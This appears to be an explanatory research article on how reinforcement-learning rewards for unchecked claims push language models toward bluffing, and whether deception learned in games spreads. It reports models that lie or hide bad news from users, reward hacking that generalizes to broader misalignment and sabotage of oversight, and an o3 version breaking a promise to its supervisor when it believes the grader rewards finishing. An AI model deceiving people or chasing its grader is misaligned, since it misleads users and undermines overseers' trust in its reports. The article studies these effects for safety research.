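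The rule follows from how the models learn. The training method samples eight answers to the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that a successful refutation earns a reward of 1, an unchecked claim earns 0.81, and the model's refutations succeed 77% of the time, for an average reward of 0.77. If six of the eight answers are refutations and two are unchecked bluffs, the overall average is 0.78. The bluffs are 0.03 above it and the refutations are on average 0.01 below, so bluffing becomes more common. The ratio pr/b is about 0.95 in this example; if it were above 1, training would make honest answers more common instead.

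Bottman and Oblomkov tested the threshold in seven combinations of model and task. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict on at most 20% of the questions where the unchecked claim is false. In two combinations, though, the model stayed honest in some runs with ratios slightly below 1, where the simple rule predicts collapse.

### Why honesty is a race

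The models kept attempting the honest task below the threshold because practice made them better at it. In the example above, a model that raises its success rate from 77% to 86% earns an average of 0.86 for a refutation, which is more than the 0.81 for bluffing. But the model has to attempt refutations to improve, and the reward is making those attempts rarer. Honesty recovers only if the model improves enough before the attempts stop.

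To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared two rewards with the same average payment at the start. The *checker* pays for a refutation only if it is valid. The *lottery* pays at random, as often as the untrained model would have succeeded, so the model gains nothing by improving. The table counts a run as honest if the model gave the honest verdict on at least 60% of the relevant puzzles at the end:

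| Puzzles and starting ratio pr/b | Honest runs with the checker | Honest runs with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs two levels deep, 0.93 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 |
| Proofs two levels deep, 0.95 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Proofs two levels deep, 1.07 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Proofs three levels deep, 0.92 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At 0.95, honesty in the checker runs fell to 6–48%, then recovered to 68–85%. On the harder puzzles, the checker runs ended at 20–47%, short of the standard for honesty but far above the lottery runs, which ended at 0.2% or less. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checker runs stayed honest and all nine lottery runs collapsed.

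A bluff bonus in a game could similarly limit practice. If it makes bluffing attractive early in training, the agent gets less experience of the alternatives and may never learn how good they are. But poker has a safeguard that these tasks lack, because an opponent who adapts will call more often as bluffing increases. A reward that adds b for every unchecked claim stays the same however often the agent bluffs.

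### The early dip

Models just above the threshold often became less honest before they became more honest, because the unchecked claim is true on some questions. When a program is correct, training reinforces the verdict "correct". Early in training, an update on one program shifts the verdict on nearly all of them, so the model also becomes more likely to call buggy programs correct.

This pull weakens as the model settles on one verdict for correct programs, because eight identical verdicts give the training method no reason to change the verdict. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition for honesty to rise at a given step as

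p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where p̃ is the current success rate, with more weight on questions where the model still wavers, and κ is the pull from the other questions. As κ falls towards zero, the condition becomes the simple rule again.

In the easier logic puzzles, honesty at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94%, then climbed back to between 94% and 98%. In programming, honesty at a ratio of 1.25 fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A designer who looked only at the drop could easily conclude that the reward had failed.

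Removing the correct programs from training got rid of the dip but caused a different failure. One model then caught 92% of the bugs after 10 steps, compared with 26% when it trained on both correct and buggy programs. By step 30, however, it called every correct program buggy.

### Paying too much for honesty

If bluffing is the danger, it seems safest to pay as much as possible for the honest verdict. In programming this went wrong too. Both models caught more bugs at a ratio of 3, but they also began to find bugs that weren't there:

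| Model | Correct programs called correct before training | After training at pr/b = 2 | After training at pr/b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 74% | 78% | 52% |

The answer "buggy" is honest when a program has a bug and false when it is correct. A large reward for finding bugs pushed the models towards answering "buggy" regardless of the program, so the reward for honesty became a poor proxy for accuracy. Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated from measurements made before training that this would begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

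They suggest giving a large reward for valid honest answers at first and reducing it once the model has improved. On the easier puzzles, they trained a model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for another 100 steps. When they used the lottery in the high-reward phase instead, honesty fell to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. This means that much of the benefit came from the model's improved skill.

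The collapsed models seem to have kept track of the truth, so it is fair to call their answers bluffs. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to one model's internal activity on the easier puzzles to tell provable statements from unprovable ones. In the ten models that started from this one and collapsed, the same classifier still ranked a provable statement above an unprovable one 92% to 99% of the time.

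The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and each programming result comes from a single run. The exact thresholds may not carry over to larger models. The mechanism seems more general, since a guaranteed reward for an unchecked claim will compete with an uncertain reward for a checked one in any model that learns this way.

### Does deception learned in a game spread?

An agent that plays only Kuhn poker can't deceive anyone outside the game, but a language model that learns to mislead people in a game might also mislead them when it is used for work. No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this directly by training one model with a reward for deception in a game and another without that reward, then comparing their honesty outside the game.

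The closest is *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, which rewarded models for winning three games with secret roles and added nothing for deception. Qwen3-4B first imitated the turns of winning players, then learned from its own wins and losses. The researchers tested it at each stage on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a fault in a product:

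| Stage | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitating winners | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 steps of learning from wins | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 steps of learning from wins | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Learning from wins reduced outright lies, but the model replaced them with partial lies, in which it concealed something or gave an evasive answer. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly after the imitation stage.

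The model's play changed in a similar way. When it had a secret role, it stated known falsehoods in 13% of its speeches after imitation and 7% after 240 steps, while accusations against players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%. The other players can check a false statement against the record of the game, but they usually can't disprove a suspicion. *Lies We Can See* (2026) mentions earlier work in which imposters in text-based games also relied more on equivocation than on outright lies.

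The similarity suggests that a habit from the games carried over to the assistant's work, but other explanations are possible. The model also played on the side that looks for hidden players, so practice at deceiving was only part of its training. The same language model played the human and judged the conversations. Since no version of the model received a deception reward, the experiment can't show what such a reward would add.

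Other studies give reasons to expect some habits learned in games to spread beyond them. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports that language models trained by self-play on two-player zero-sum games, including Kuhn poker, became better at reasoning in general. If reasoning skills carry over from such games, other habits might too. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested leading models on a new game that never tells players to deceive. Every model deceived, at rates ranging from 6% to 100% and averaging 73%. The researchers speculate that the models acquired this tendency in training and would show it wherever the incentives are similar. Two methods developed to make models more honest in other situations also worked in the game. This is evidence of a link between honesty inside and outside games, although it shows transfer into a game and the concern here is transfer out of one.

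Training a model to win people over can also produce lies, even when lying itself isn't rewarded. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Sales, votes and engagement went up, and so did misleading product claims and made-up facts. These tasks resemble a game where the reward depends on winning or losing, but they had no rule that would lead the audience to expect false claims.

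*Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which trained a model to play Werewolf, describes bluffing in the game as fundamentally different from real-world deception. The two certainly differ morally, because the players have agreed to the bluffing. But in the same passage, the paper says developers should make sure the ability stays within games, which would be unnecessary if it could not spread beyond them.

Experiments on cheating suggest that narrow or harmless misbehaviour learned in training can spread. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on more than a thousand examples of reward hacking in low-stakes tasks such as writing poems. They report in *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* that the models went on to exploit new kinds of reward and, in some cases, to misbehave in ways unrelated to rewards. Golechha, Black and Bloom write in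 *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that Anthropic found a similar spread in models that learned to cheat on realistic coding tasks.

Misbehaviour doesn't always spread so broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found more deception and more sabotage of oversight after models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, but no general misbehaviour. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that training that doesn't involve cheating, such as on insecure code, wrong mathematics or bad medical advice, also made models less honest in other situations.

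All these models learned behaviour their users or developers wouldn't want, whereas the rules of poker allow bluffing. A model that learns to bluff when the game permits it has less reason to deceive elsewhere than one that learns to deceive whenever deception is rewarded. Some developers already use a related technique called *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the rewarded behaviour is acceptable in that setting. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites evidence that this helps but doesn't fully prevent bad habits from spreading. Clear rules about when bluffing is allowed would probably also help only partially.

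### Learning to please the grader

A model trained with a bluff bonus might instead learn to find out what the scoring program rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues call this *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model forms an idea of its *grader* (the process that scores it) and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that pursues reward then behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader and the developers favored different behavior. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's described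 the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behavior shows whether the model follows the grader or the developers.

They applied this to an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for the task:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
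|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest or very dishonest depending on what it predicted would score well. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences on harmless coding style choices more than earlier ones did, although the increase was weaker on some tasks.

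Training that taught models to cheat on tests also made them more sensitive to the grader. Beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's choice between two coding styles by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew less, from 2 points to 15.

Højmark and colleagues studied coding and honesty tasks, not games, so their results don't show that a bluff bonus would produce reward-seeking. But they do show why good behaviour in a test might not reveal what a model has learned. A language model trained with a bluff bonus could learn to bluff in that game, to mislead people whenever it is useful, or to do whatever the grader rewards. Its behaviour during training would look the same in all three cases. In an honesty test outside the game, a model that had learned only to bluff in the game could tell the truth. A model that had learned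 to do whatever the grader rewards could also tell the truth, because it predicted that the test rewards honesty.

The same method could distinguish these two cases. A researcher could train copies of the model to hold opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards lying in, say, a sales conversation, and compare how often each copy lies. If the copy that expects a reward for lying lies more, the model has learned to seek reward. If both copies stay honest, the model's bluffing is probably confined to the game.
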